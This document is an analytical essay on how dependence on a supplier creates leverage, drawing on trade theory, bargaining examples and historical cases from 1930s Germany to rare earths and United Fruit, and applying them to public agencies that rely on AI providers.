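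### Hirschman on trade and power

Hirschman distinguished two ways trade makes a country more powerful. The supply effect comes from the goods themselves. A country that imports oil and metals can equip a larger army than one that relies on its own. The influence effect comes from a trading partner's fear of losing the trade. A sovereign government can stop its people from trading with another country, so any partner that would suffer if trade stopped has a reason to keep that government happy. In AI, a state that uses advanced models to strengthen its army benefits from the supply effect, and a state has influence over others if it can cut off their access to those models.

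This influence depends on how much the partner gains from the trade and on how long and painful it would be to adjust to losing it. Hirschman also counted the people in the partner country who live off the trade as a source of influence, because they will press their government to avoid a quarrel.

A stoppage hurts both sides, so the side that can bear it more easily has the advantage. Suppose a country whose total trade is 1,000 a year trades 10 of it with a country whose total is 20. If that trade stops, the large country has to replace 1 percent of its trade and the small one has to replace half. Hirschman concluded that a government seeking power would do well to trade with small, poor countries. He also wanted to measure how far a country's trade was concentrated on a few partners, and Akimitsu notes that the concentration index goes back to this book.

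Dependence can turn into power without anyone planning it. Hirschman thought that ordinary trade between a big country and a small one already contained the elements of power, even if nobody meant to create them.

Hirschman later decided that he had overlooked a difference in attention. In his 1978 essay *Beyond asymmetry*, he argued that a dependent country thinks hard about how to escape, while the dominant country is busy with matters it cares about more. A provider with thousands of customers may likewise give little thought to any one benefits office. But the office needs more than attention to train caseworkers, so this difference helps only if the office starts early or can wait.

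### A bargain with and without a fallback

Suppose an AI service is worth 100 a year to an agency. For simplicity, assume that the supplier has no costs and would earn nothing elsewhere if the talks failed, and that the two sides split the gains from a deal equally.

If the agency has a fallback worth 80, an agreement worth 100 creates a gain of only 20. The two sides split the gain equally, so the supplier receives 10 and the agency keeps 90. If the agency then lets its fallback decay until it is worth only 20, the gain rises to 80. The supplier now receives 40, four times as much for the same service, and the agency keeps 60.

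Instead of raising the price by 30, the supplier could leave it at 10 and ask the agency to stop publishing the model's error rates, a concession that would leave the agency 30 worse off. The agency would again keep 60, far more than the 20 it would have after a break. An agency with a fallback worth 80 would reject those terms.

The more dependent side will not necessarily make political concessions. *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (1988), an article that applies bargaining theory to relations between states, shows that two sides will trade money for concessions only if the trade leaves both better off than bargaining over money alone. Whether both would be better off has nothing to do with which side is more dependent.

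Extending the example shows why dependence can make the agency poorer without determining whether error rates stay public. Suppose secrecy about error rates is worth 40 to the supplier, and the agency would accept it for a price cut of at least 30. If they split the difference, the supplier cuts its price by 35. With the poor fallback, the price falls from 40 to 5. With the good one, it falls from 10 to minus 25, so the supplier provides the service free and pays the agency 25. The agency gives up publication in both cases. If secrecy were worth only 25 to the supplier, it would not offer a large enough price cut, and the error rates would stay public in both cases.

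This serious objection assumes that money can move freely in either direction, but a supplier that paid a ministry to keep quiet would probably face a corruption inquiry. If the price can't go below zero, the agency with the good fallback refuses, because free service minus a cost of 30 leaves it with 70, less than the 80 it can have on its own. The dependent agency still accepts its discount. So when suppliers can't pay agencies, a poor fallback can lead an agency to sell a public right it would otherwise keep.

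The calculation also assumes that the agency's negotiators care about the full cost of 30. If most of it falls on claimants who never learn how often the model is wrong, officials may give up the right for much less. The 1988 article leaves out this kind of domestic politics by design.

### Control of a hub

Hirschman mostly compared pairs of countries. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, look at networks, such as those that carry payments and internet traffic. Newcomers to a network tend to connect where many others already have, so a few hubs end up handling most of the traffic. A state with authority over a hub can put pressure on people who have no direct dealings with that state. For example, after the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, it threatened penalties against foreign firms that might have no presence there.

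Farrell and Newman describe two effects of controlling a hub. The panopticon effect is the ability to learn from what passes through the hub. It is named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could watch everyone else. The chokepoint effect is the ability to deny others access to the hub or penalise their use of it. Britain had both abilities before the First World War, when the world's trade, insurance and telegraph cables were largely under British control.

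A state with a hub on its territory has these powers only if its laws and agencies can compel the hub's operator. Farrell and Newman find that the United States and its allies could monitor and block financial messages as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could obtain information from American companies but had no domestic institution that could order another country cut off.

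SWIFT, the financial hub that carries payment instructions between banks, began as an attempt to avoid dependence. In the 1970s First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, developed its own system for sending these instructions. Its competitors feared having to rely on it, so a group of European and American banks set up SWIFT as a cooperative near Brussels. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. The banks had avoided relying on a rival, but they had created a single point at which governments could watch or exclude them.

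Customers send AI providers the text of claims, contracts and computer code, and a state with authority over a provider may be able to demand whatever it has stored. The US Commerce Department's licence order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed that the American government can also block access, at least to some models.

The comparison with SWIFT is limited because an agency can change its AI model without asking anyone else to move, while a bank can't easily leave SWIFT alone when the banks it deals with still use it. Farrell and Newman exclude markets with many sellers and no shared infrastructure from their argument. They also report the opposing view of Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who expected networks to have several hubs and to become less unequal over time. At present, the market for models looks more like what Keohane and Nye expected, while advanced chipmaking is closer to what Farrell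 and Newman describe.

### What leverage can be used for

Withdrawing service is the bluntest way for a supplier to use its leverage, and the most wasteful, because a supplier that has already left has nothing more to threaten. A supplier that wants something from a buyer will usually get more by letting the buyer fear a cutoff than by carrying one out. The exception is a government that wants to stop a rival from using advanced AI at all, since withdrawal is then the goal.

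Commercial leverage mostly affects price and terms. A provider can charge more, insist on a longer contract, accept less liability for mistakes or claim the right to train on a customer's data.

A provider can also limit what its product will do. A steelmaker can't control how a beam is used after delivery, but a company that runs a model on its own machines can change which requests the model refuses at any time. Many limits are sensible, such as a refusal to help design a weapon, and some follow from law. But the provider has power over a public body if it can block lawful tasks that the body has no other way to do.

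Finally, a business can influence a government without making any threat, because the economy relies on business investment. This is called structural power. In "The Market as Prison" (1982), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argues that the market constrains policymaking in this way. Governments need jobs and growth, but in a market economy private firms decide whether to invest and hire. If a reform makes investment less profitable, some firms will invest less. Lindblom's argument is that many reforms therefore automatically bring punishment in the form of unemployment or a sluggish economy (Farrelly, 2007, *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*). Politicians who foresee these effects drop the reform before anyone complains.

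Structural power differs from lobbying in that a firm can have it without asking for anything. In 1977 Lindblom called the advantage that firms get from governments' reliance on their investment the "privileged position of business". Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* illustrates it with the dealings between Elon Musk and the social democratic government of Brandenburg, the German state where Tesla opened a factory. The government doesn't have to be a customer, either. A minister whose department uses no AI might still abandon a rule on auditing models for fear that a company will build its next data centre elsewhere.

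The power Lindblom describes has limits. Governments have raised minimum wages and restricted pollution despite warnings about investment, and in Farrelly's summary, the market represses change without stopping it completely. A company can't move a finished data centre, so its bargaining position is weaker after construction than before. Business also needs government. A review of Lindblom's work in The New York Review of Books attributes to him the rule that markets exist only under the protection of political authority.

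Structural power is also hard to detect. A minister who drops the audit rule out of fear looks the same from outside as one who thinks it was badly designed. Internal papers that give the reason would be better evidence, as would a comparison of similar governments that depend on AI investment to different degrees.

### Is being at another's mercy already a loss?

Suppose the agency's fallback has dropped from 80 to 20, but a generous provider still charges only 10. The agency still keeps 90. Has it lost anything?

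In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their choices at will, even if that person never does. His standard example is a slave who can do as he likes, but only because his kind master allows it. On this view, the agency has lost some independence because its low price now depends on the provider's goodwill. Pettit is concerned with people's freedom, so the loss matters most where the agency's weakness puts claimants or voters at somebody's mercy.

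Pettit objects to uncontrolled power, not to people relying on one another. A contract that a court will enforce, or a regulator that can overrule a provider, makes the provider's power less arbitrary even if the customer remains just as reliant on the service.

Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is. If a powerful person almost certainly won't interfere, they argue, others lose very little freedom. If the mere power to interfere made others unfree, almost everybody would count as unfree, since a large enough group of neighbours could always band together against any one of us. Pettit answers that people who depend on goodwill learn to flatter and to avoid giving offence. The critics can accept this and count the flattery as the loss of freedom, because a person who has to stay on good terms with someone can no longer both do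 as she likes and speak her mind.

The two sides differ less over AI contracts than they seem to, because even an agency that cares only about the probability of interference has a reason to worry about powers that nobody has used yet. That probability is hard to estimate over ten years, during which a provider may change owners or its home country may change its government.

### When leverage fails

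A supplier has less power to threaten a customer it needs. In the bargaining example, suppose a break with the agency that has the poor fallback would cost the supplier 30 because it would alarm other customers. An agreement would then avoid that loss as well as create the gain of 80, leaving 110 to share. The supplier's half is 55, but 30 of that is the avoided loss, so the price falls from 40 to 25.

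A rival can weaken the supplier's position without winning the contract. If another company offers an equally good service, the agency's fallback is worth nearly 100, minus the rival's price and the switching cost. The rival doesn't help if it can't start before people miss their rent, or if the same government can order both companies to stop.

Threats also lead customers to look for alternatives. According to historical work that Farrell and Newman cite, Germany responded to Britain's hold on undersea cables by trying to develop wireless. The banks that founded SWIFT sought an alternative without waiting for a threat. But alternatives take time to build, and an office that needs eighteen months to rebuild its staff will probably give way in the current dispute, even if it resolves never to be in that position again.

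A state may also compel the supplier to serve. When SWIFT refused to admit the French post office's banking arm, the European Commission treated SWIFT as a monopoly, and in 1997 SWIFT committed to changing its membership rules. A government can do this most easily to a company under its jurisdiction. If the supplier is foreign, its home government may order it not to serve, and that government then holds the leverage, whatever the supplier would prefer.

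A claim that a supplier or government has leverage over a buyer is therefore convincing to the extent that these conditions hold:

- The buyer would lose something important and could not replace it before serious harm was done.
- The party making the threat would lose less from a break, including any other customers it scared away.
- No rival beyond that party's control could take over in time.
- That party has the legal authority and the technical means to stop or change the service, and no court or other government can make it continue.
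- The demand would cost the buyer, or the officials who decide for it, less than a break would.

Structural power involves no demands, so the test is instead whether officials gave up a measure they wanted because they expected investment to suffer.

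## What happened when countries depended on a foreign supplier?

Governments have tried many times to use the power Hirschman described, through trade in farm goods, oil, gas and metals. They often won small or temporary concessions but rarely got what they most wanted. When they openly cut off trade, the other side usually looked for alternatives.

### Germany and southeastern Europe in the 1930s

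In the case Hirschman studied most closely, Germany had influence largely because it was a customer. After the financial crisis of 1931, Germany and the farming countries to its southeast were short of foreign currency, so they began to trade through clearing agreements, which let them exchange goods without sending money across the border. A German firm that bought Bulgarian tobacco paid marks into an account in Berlin, and Bulgaria's central bank paid the grower in Bulgarian currency. When a Bulgarian firm bought German machinery, it paid its own central bank, and the manufacturer received marks from the Berlin account. By the mid-1930s Germany had 19 clearing agreements, 7 of them with countries in Central and Southeastern Europe, according to Roselli's *Germany's and Italy's Relations with Southeastern Europe* (2014).

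The system gave Germany leverage over countries that sold it more than they bought from it. Suppose Bulgaria sold Germany tobacco for 100 million marks and bought machinery for 70 million. Bulgaria would then have a claim of 30 million marks that it could spend only in Germany, so it would have a reason to buy German goods even if similar goods were cheaper elsewhere. A quarrel with Berlin would also put the 30 million at risk.

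These countries accepted the terms because they had few other customers. According to *L'Europe du sud-est dans la politique économique du Troisième Reich*, the exchange rate overvalued the mark, but the Western powers had little interest in trading with Hungary, Romania or Yugoslavia and declined to offer similar agreements.

Gross's *Export Empire* describes how Germany became the Balkan states' largest trading partner, their main source of development aid and their diplomatic patron. Historians disagree about how much of this was due to Nazi trade policy. Ritschl's *Nazi economic imperialism and the exploitation of the small* (2001) uses secret German records of foreign exchange balances from 1938 to 1940 and concludes that trade policy alone had only a small effect. The region had already lost much of its trade with the Soviet Union, and Ritschl's adjusted figures resemble the pattern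 of 1913, so Germany may largely have recovered its earlier position.

Only some of the countries that traded heavily with Germany sided with it. Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria joined its alliance in 1940 and 1941. Yugoslavia signed too, but officers overthrew its government two days later and Germany invaded. Greece, which also traded heavily with Germany, fought against it. By then Germany had defeated France and could offer its allies pieces of their neighbours' territory, so it is hard to say how much trade contributed to any of these decisions.

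### The oil embargo of 1973

In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab oil producers banned sales to the United States and the Netherlands, which they regarded as supporters of Israel. They also cut their total output. Camilleri, in *ABC News Commentary*, explains that the producers would give friendly states their usual supply, cut supply to neutral states by another 5 percent each month, and sell nothing to hostile states.

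The ban on the Netherlands soon failed because oil companies could reroute their tankers. They sent Rotterdam the Iranian and Nigerian oil that they had meant for Britain and France, and sent Arab oil elsewhere. A city official told Time, in *THE NETHERLANDS*, that "the embargo could continue indefinitely and it would not make any difference." Hellema, Wiebes and Witte find that Dutch oil imports at the end of 1973 had fallen no more than those of other Western countries, and that some "friendly" European states suffered more. The Dutch could also have passed a shortage on to other countries, since they normally used less than 20 percent of the oil that came through the Netherlands, according to a US government paper in the State Department's published records. Rerouting also helped the United States, which relied on Arab oil far less than Europe or Japan did.

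Rerouting tankers could not offset the production cut, because it added no oil to the total supply. According to the same US paper, Arab output was 25 percent below its September level. In December a CIA report (1973) forecast that Europe's oil supply would be 10 to 12 percent below normal by January, and 15 to 17 percent below by April if the producers made further cuts. The European Commission estimated that a 20 percent shortfall could reduce the Community's output by 2 to 3 percent and raise unemployment from 2 percent to about 5 percent, according to another CIA report (1973).

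European governments changed their diplomacy within weeks. On 6 November the nine members of the European Community called for an end to Israel's occupation of the territory it took in 1967, and Japan shifted its position soon afterwards. Camilleri attributes both changes to fear of an embargo. Hansard (1973) records that when a British MP asked whether the government would help the Dutch, a minister pointed to the Community's declaration.

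The declaration was a real concession, but the Nine gave up little by making it, and some of them may have wanted it anyway. According to *The Netherlands and the Oil Crisis*, the Dutch had been vetoing a more pro-Arab policy within the Community. The Dutch signed the declaration too, but the producers kept the embargo on them. The producers mainly demanded that Israel withdraw completely to its 1949 armistice lines (Wikipedia). They ended the embargo on the United States in March 1974, although Israel had not done so.

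### Russian gas

Gas was harder to reroute than oil because most of Europe's supply arrived by pipeline. Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled gas company, cut off Ukraine in January 2006 and again in January 2009, in disputes over prices and debts. The second time, gas also stopped flowing through Ukraine to the rest of Europe for about two weeks. Ukraine agreed to pay more after both disputes. In 2010, a new Ukrainian government friendlier to Moscow also made a political concession, letting Russia keep its naval base in Crimea for another 25 years in return for cheaper gas.

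Germany treated the pipeline's route as the problem. In 2011 it began receiving gas directly from Russia through Nord Stream, a pipeline under the Baltic Sea, which made it less dependent on Ukraine but more dependent on Russia. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany was getting about half its gas from Russia. The University of Bonn (2022) explained that Germany could replace Russian oil and coal fairly easily, but that gas was harder to replace because Germany had no pipelines from other regions and there were few terminals for gas arriving by ship.

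Germans then argued about whether their economy could survive without Russian energy. *What if?* (Bachmann, Bayer and colleagues, 2024) estimated that an abrupt stop to these imports would reduce output by 0.5 to 3 percent in the short run. For comparison, output fell by 4.5 percent in 2020, during the pandemic. Other fuels and suppliers would fill only part of the gap within twelve months, according to EconPol Europe's *Stopping Russian Energy Imports Could Cost Germany 3 Percent* (2022).

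The size of the loss depends on how easily people can replace gas. Suppose gas makes up 1 percent of an economy's costs and the supply falls by 30 percent. If every product needed gas in a fixed proportion, output would also fall by 30 percent. If producers could replace gas as easily as a common textbook formula assumes (an elasticity of substitution of 1), output would fall by about 0.4 percent. With an elasticity of 0.1, a 10 percent rise in the relative price of gas reduces its relative use by only about 1 percent. Output would then fall by 2.3 percent, so even a little flexibility prevents most of the damage. In an early summary on VoxEU, the economists' main model gave a loss of only 0.2 to 0.3 percent, even with low elasticities.

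Gazprom soon stopped the trade itself. Russia demanded payment in roubles and cut off several European buyers that refused. Gazprom reduced the flow through Nord Stream in June 2022 and stopped it completely by early September. Germany used less gas, bought more from Norway and other suppliers, and opened its first floating import terminal in December. Its economy grew in 2022 and shrank modestly in 2023. This was much closer to the economists' forecast than to the collapse some industrialists had predicted.

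This was easier for Germany than the scenario Bachmann and colleagues had modelled, because Gazprom cut supplies in stages over a summer and Germany had time to fill its gas stores before winter. The government also spent heavily to shield households and firms, and chemical plants reduced production. But Germany kept supporting Ukraine, and Gazprom lost most of its best export market.

### Chinese rare earths

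Rare earths are 17 metals used in powerful magnets, electronics and weapons. Before 2010, Japan bought more than 90 percent of its supply from China, according to *Politics, markets, and rare commodities* (Vekasi, 2018). In September 2010, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat after a collision near islands that both countries claim. Japanese companies soon reported that Chinese customs officials were blocking rare-earth shipments, and Japan released the captain within days. In a government survey that October, all 31 responding firms that traded in rare earths reported difficulty importing them.

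It isn't certain that China ordered an embargo, and China always denied it. Johnston (2013), in *How New and Assertive Is China's New Assertiveness?*, checked Japanese customs records for six categories of rare earths at four ports. An embargo should have reduced imports nearly everywhere, but they rose in 46 percent of cases from August to September, and in 17 percent from September to October. Gholz and Hughes (2021) reply that the normal trade was so small that one ship carrying some smuggled metal could meet much of Japan's demand. They believe China tried to stop exports, and note that Japanese officials thought so at the time.

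It is also unclear whether pressure over rare earths led Japan to release the captain. China had cancelled official meetings and arrested four Japanese citizens too, and a Chinese official told Johnston that Japan normally released such fishermen quickly. China gained nothing in the larger dispute over the islands, which Japan still controls and effectively nationalised in 2012.

Japan offered companies about 42 billion yen ($513 million) to use less rare earth material, recycle more and find new suppliers. By early 2018, China's share of Japan's rare earth imports had fallen to around 60 percent by weight. Vekasi compares Japan with the United States, which faced similar market conditions but no political pressure and diversified much less.

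Japan reduced its dependence no further. China still supplied about 60 percent of its rare earths in January 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Japan says China's dual-use export ban 'unacceptable', rare earths in crosshairs*. Japan relied even more on China for the heavier rare earths, which are scarcer and harder to buy elsewhere. After Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, China banned exports to Japan for military use and restricted civilian supplies. Japan's imports of raw dysprosium, a heavy rare earth used in car motors, fell by 82 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Japanese official statistics cited in *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026) by Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

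The restrictions hurt Japanese manufacturers, but by June Takaichi had not withdrawn her remarks, according to The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026). One economist had estimated in January that a full year without Chinese rare earths would reduce Japan's output by 0.43 percent, a loss the government could choose to bear even if some carmakers couldn't.

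China had more success with the United States. In April 2025, as President Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. In October it announced much wider controls, covering even products with traces of certain rare earths, as Bloomberg's *China Formalizes Rare Earth Curbs Suspension After Trade Truce* (2025) describes. Three weeks later Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a truce, and China suspended the October controls for a year.

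In return, the United States suspended for a year a new rule that extended its export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by firms already restricted. It also dropped a planned 100 percent tariff and, according to Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement*, agreed to halve a 20 percent tariff linked to fentanyl. China promised to buy American crops and to help stop fentanyl shipments.

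Much of the deal only reversed steps the two governments had recently taken against each other, and the German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi Summit* judges that it returned trade relations to where they had stood before September. The ownership rule is the most revealing concession because the United States gave up a security measure, at least for a year, in a bargain over supplies.

China can still renew the pressure. The White House claimed in 2025 that new general licences amounted to removing the April controls, but the controls were still in force in December 2026, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In November 2026 China extended its suspension of both the October controls and its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States by only two months. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical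 minerals* (2026) adds that other controls on these minerals remain. The short extensions force the United States to negotiate under a deadline.

### The cases compared

| Case | Dependence | Time to replace | Main demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southeastern Europe, 1930s | Germany was the largest trading partner | Unclear, as Western powers declined similar deals | Raw materials and political alignment | Favourable trade; alignment came mostly with war |
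| Oil, 1973 | Arab producers cut output by 25% | Weeks to reroute supply, but no quick way to replace the lost output | Full Israeli withdrawal | European and Japanese statements, but no full withdrawal |
| Russian gas, Germany, 2022 | About half of its gas | Under a year, at high cost | Payment in roubles and less support for Ukraine | Germany kept supporting Ukraine |
| Rare earths, Japan, 2010 | Over 90% of imports | Years, and only in part | The captain's release | Release within days, perhaps for other reasons |
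| Rare earths, United States, 2025 | China refines about 90% of world supply | Probably years | Relief from tariffs and export rules | Lower tariffs and a one-year suspension of the ownership rule |
| Rare earths, Japan, 2026 | About 60% of imports, more for some metals | Not achieved after six months | Withdrawal of the Taiwan remarks | No withdrawal by June |

Controlling a large share of a country's supply did not guarantee a supplier a large concession. Suppliers did best when they asked for something the other government could easily give up, such as a statement, the release of a prisoner or the removal of a recent tariff, and worst when they demanded that it abandon an ally or a territorial claim.

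### Threats that leave no trace

These cases are well known because somebody stopped or restricted a supply, or appeared to, which makes them a biased sample. A buyer that will eventually give in is better off doing so before a cut-off, so open cut-offs may mostly involve buyers who were unusually willing to resist.

In 1973, Arab oil producers imposed a full embargo on the Netherlands but won few concessions from the Dutch. Other European countries and Japan moved towards the Arab position, partly to avoid being embargoed too. A historian who studied only the embargoed countries would conclude that the embargo had failed and would miss most of its effect.

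Suppose there are 100 disputes in which a supplier privately hints at a cut-off. In 50 of them the buyer concedes at once, and in 40 it refuses and the supplier lets the matter drop. In the other 10 the supplier carries out the threat, and 2 buyers then give in. Counting only the cut-offs gives a success rate of 20 percent, but the supplier got its way in 52 of the 100 disputes.

The cut-offs could also exaggerate the supplier's power. If only 5 buyers had conceded privately and 85 had refused without consequence, the true success rate would be 7 percent. Failed hints go unrecorded just as successful ones do, so the difficulty of observing silent leverage is no reason to assume that there is a great deal of it.

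German policy before 2022 is an ambiguous example. Germany let Russia build a second Baltic gas pipeline after it annexed Crimea in 2014. The decision alone doesn't show whether ministers feared losing Russian gas, thought trade would make Russia less aggressive, or simply wanted cheap energy.

### Is access to AI like oil or gas?

An AI provider can withdraw a hosted model faster than a supplier could withdraw gas or rare earths. After a gas company closes a pipeline, customers can still use the gas they have stored, and Japanese firms had stocks of rare earths. Gholz and Hughes describe one company that had a year's supply of recyclable magnet waste. During the crisis, its customers asked it to store more instead of using it up. A benefits office that relies on a hosted model can't store next month's decisions, because the claims haven't arrived yet. When Anthropic switched off two groups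 of models in June 2026, its customers had no reserve unless they had already arranged another model.

An AI provider may also lose less than a gas supplier by withdrawing service. Russia couldn't easily sell its pipeline gas elsewhere because the pipes led to Europe. A cloud company can use the same processors to serve another customer the next day, though it may still lose the trust of its remaining customers.

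But unlike oil, software can be copied. An open-weight model on a buyer's own machines is like a stockpile that never runs out, although the model falls behind newer ones and the machines eventually wear out. A buyer that rents access to a model may also find a replacement quickly, because a rival AI company with spare processors can accept a new customer within hours, while a mine or a gas terminal takes months or years to build. If an entire country had to switch at once, the rivals might not have enough processors, and the shortage would then look more like the production cut of 1973 than the ban on oil sales to the Dutch.

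Rerouting access to a closed model is less certain to work. Nobody can tell from a barrel of oil which country will burn it, but an AI company runs its model itself and can refuse particular accounts. A buyer might still get access through a reseller abroad. And if a provider can't tell foreign users from domestic ones, as happened to Anthropic in June, excluding foreigners also cuts off users at home, which makes such an order more damaging for the government that gives it.

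Germany and Japan also had an advantage that some AI users may lack. When they lost access to a material, they still had the engineers and factories to adapt, by turning down furnaces or redesigning magnets. An office that has replaced its caseworkers with an AI model no longer has the people who could adapt if it lost the model. Such an office would probably cope less well than Germany did in 2022, unless another model was ready to take over.

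## What happened when governments depended on private companies?

Russia's gas company and China's customs officers answered to their governments, but most AI providers are private firms. These firms mainly want money and favourable laws, and a government can regulate them if it has authority over them. Governments have relied on private firms for a railway, gold in a financial crisis, a route to foreign markets and an army's communications. Some of these governments later regained control.

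### The Southern Pacific Railroad in California

California's farmers and merchants needed a railroad to sell their goods, though the state government could have done its own work without one. The Central Pacific, which renamed itself the Southern Pacific in the 1880s, finished its part of the first transcontinental line in 1869 with generous public subsidies. It soon had near-total control of transport into, out of and within the state, according to Gendzel's *The People versus the Octopus*.

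The company's freight charges rose and fell with the price of the goods it carried, regardless of what the journey cost. If a farmer spent $20 growing a ton of wheat that sold for $30 at its destination, a railroad with no rival could charge almost $10 to carry it. If the price rose to $35, it could charge almost $15, and the farmer would be no better off.

Towns also had to pay for a rail connection. In 1872 Charles Crocker, one of the railroad's owners, told the Los Angeles council that if it refused, "I will make the grass grow in the streets of your city." The county's voters approved a subsidy that year.

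California adopted a new constitution in 1879 to regulate and tax the railroad, and Gendzel thinks this pushed the company into politics. Its lobbyists and lawyers bribed legislators, judges and newspaper editors, and its agents controlled party conventions and regulators' decisions. For three decades California had the legal power to regulate the company, but rates stayed high and the company's taxes stayed low.

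Federal law was also weak at first. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required "reasonable and just" rates on journeys between states and set up a commission to hear complaints. But in 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that the commission had no power to set rates. It could declare a charge of $10 unreasonable, but if the railroad then charged $9.50, the customer had to complain again. Congress did not give the commission power to set maximum rates until 1906.

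In 1910 Hiram Johnson, a lawyer who had prosecuted San Francisco's corrupt political boss, ran for governor on a promise to "kick the Southern Pacific out of politics", as Macmillan's *Progressive Government* recounts. He won by 177,000 votes to 155,000, according to History News Network. The next legislature strengthened the state's railroad commission. In October 1911 voters approved the initiative, the referendum and the recall, which let citizens pass laws, repeal them and remove officials. Reformers reasoned that a company could bribe a legislature but not a majority of the voters. Wealthy interests soon began using these tools too. Gendzel describes how saloon and brothel owners organised the recall of a senator who had voted against their trades.

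Some historians think the railroad was less of a villain than this story suggests. Richard Orsi's *Sunset Limited* (2005) stresses that the company's interests often matched the state's, because it earned more when farms and towns grew. A Fox and Hounds Daily commentary, *After 100 Years, It's Time To Stop Bashing The Railroad* (2011), calls Johnson's campaign "classical spin". It argues that the company's influence was already waning by 1910 and that Johnson won because oil, farming, banking and manufacturing firms, all unhappy customers of the railroad, supported him. The company also had rivals by then, as the Santa Fe had reached Los Angeles in the 1880s and the Western Pacific had finished a line to the San Francisco Bay in 1909.

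Gendzel's evidence of bribery and the claim of waning influence can both be right, since they mostly concern different decades. If they are, competitors and rich customers deserve some of the credit usually given to the voters of 1910 for reducing that influence.

### J. P. Morgan and the US Treasury

In the 1890s the US Treasury promised to exchange dollars for gold, but the country had no central bank to help it keep that promise. By February 1895, after two years of depression, the Treasury had nearly run out of gold. Congress would not authorise another loan. President Grover Cleveland at first refused to see J. P. Morgan, the country's leading banker, because he feared looking subservient to Wall Street. According to ABA Banking Journal (2020), he had no choice but to see Morgan the next morning.

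Morgan's lawyers had found a Civil War law that let the Treasury issue bonds to buy coin without asking Congress. Morgan and August Belmont, who represented the Rothschild bank, agreed to buy $62 million of thirty-year bonds with gold, as the encyclopedia entry *Morgan-Belmont Agreement* records. They also used foreign-exchange dealings to keep gold from flowing out of the Treasury again. Simon (1968), in *The Morgan-Belmont Syndicate of 1895 and Intervention in the Foreign-Exchange Market*, writes that for eight months the government "subcontracted" its responsibility for monetary stability to private businessmen.

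The bankers earned about $2 million, according to the magazine Financial History (2026), partly because Lord Rothschild insisted on paying less than Morgan had wanted to. They paid about $104.50 for each $100 of bonds. A year later the Treasury sold similar bonds at public auction for about $111. At that price, $62 million of bonds would have brought in roughly $4 million more. This difference overstates the cost of dependence, because the worst of the crisis had passed by then and the auction, unlike the bankers' deal, did not include months of protection for the gold reserve.

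Congress was partly to blame for the price. The bankers offered to accept 3 percent interest instead of 4 if Congress would promise to repay them in gold. Cleveland told Congress this would save more than $16 million over thirty years, but Congress refused.

The federal government needed Morgan again in 1907, when depositors rushed to withdraw money from New York's trust companies, which did much of the same business as banks but under looser rules. The Treasury could deposit money in banks, but it had no one who could judge overnight which trust companies deserved rescue and make their rivals pay for it. Morgan recruited the trust companies' presidents to pay for the rescues.

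During the panic of 1907, US Steel, a company J. P. Morgan had put together in 1901, wanted to buy a competitor whose shares a failing brokerage had pledged as collateral for its loans. US Steel's executives told President Theodore Roosevelt that the purchase would stop the panic from spreading, and he agreed not to oppose it. Roosevelt may have been right about the danger, but he had little time to check and relied on people who stood to gain from the purchase. The government later sued to break up US Steel and lost in 1920.

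J.P. Morgan intervened more than 40 times in ten financial crises over 50 years, according to Financial History. He was seventy during the panic of 1907, and nobody could be sure that another banker could or would do the same. In 1908 Congress set up a commission to study the banking system. In December 1913, nine months after Morgan's death, Congress created the Federal Reserve, a central bank that could lend to banks in a crisis.

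The Federal Reserve gave the government a fallback, but commercial banks kept some influence because they own its twelve regional banks and choose most of those regional banks' directors. A public institution also did not guarantee good decisions, and in the early 1930s the Federal Reserve let thousands of banks fail.

### United Fruit in Guatemala

United Fruit, an American company, owned more than 550,000 acres in Guatemala, according to The Wire's *Before Venezuela's Oil, There Were Guatemala's Bananas*. By the late 1940s it also controlled the telegraph system, the main Atlantic port and 690 of the country's 719 miles of railway. Guatemalan coffee growers needed the company's trains and docks to reach customers in the eastern United States and Europe. Earlier dictators had granted the company land and low taxes.

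Jacobo Árbenz, elected president of Guatemala in 1950, tried to make the country less dependent on the United Fruit Company. He planned a public road to the Atlantic and a public port that would compete with the company's. His 1952 land reform also took unused land from large owners. The government offered United Fruit about $600,000 for one large tract, based on the value the company had declared for tax. The US State Department demanded nearly $16 million on the company's behalf.

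In June 1954 the CIA sent a small force of exiles into Guatemala under Carlos Castillo Armas. The army would not fight for President Jacobo Árbenz, and he resigned on 27 June. Castillo Armas set up a dictatorship and gave the United Fruit Company its land back.

Historians disagree about how large a role the company played in it, and Kirkland summarizes the main positions. Stephen Schlesinger and Stephen Kinzer argue in *Bitter Fruit* (1982) that Washington acted mainly to protect United Fruit. Piero Gleijeses finds no single "convenient villain", and Jim Handy gives most weight to conflicts within Guatemala.

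The Foreign Service Journal (2004) objects that there is no proof United Fruit helped organise or carry out the coup. It quotes José Manuel Fortuny, a former leader of Guatemala's Communist Party, who said the Americans would have overthrown the government "even if we had grown no bananas." Five days after Árbenz resigned, the US Justice Department sued United Fruit for monopolising the banana trade, which would be surprising if the government had just acted on the company's behalf.

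But an absence of documents is weak evidence because, according to The Wire, the United States hid the role of economic considerations. Marshall (2024) concludes in *The United Fruit Lobby* that the company significantly influenced American officials, but that they acted mainly out of fear of communism. Economic motives and fear of communism are hard to separate. A company that has lost land to a government has a strong reason to tell Washington that the government is communist, and officials who already fear communism are likely to listen.

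The company's hold on Guatemala later weakened anyway. It settled the American lawsuit in 1958 by agreeing to create a competitor, Guatemalan governments finished the road and the port, and in 1972 the company sold its remaining plantations there to Del Monte. But the end of the country's dependence on United Fruit did not restore democracy, and the army dominated Guatemalan politics until the mid-1980s, more than a decade after the sale.

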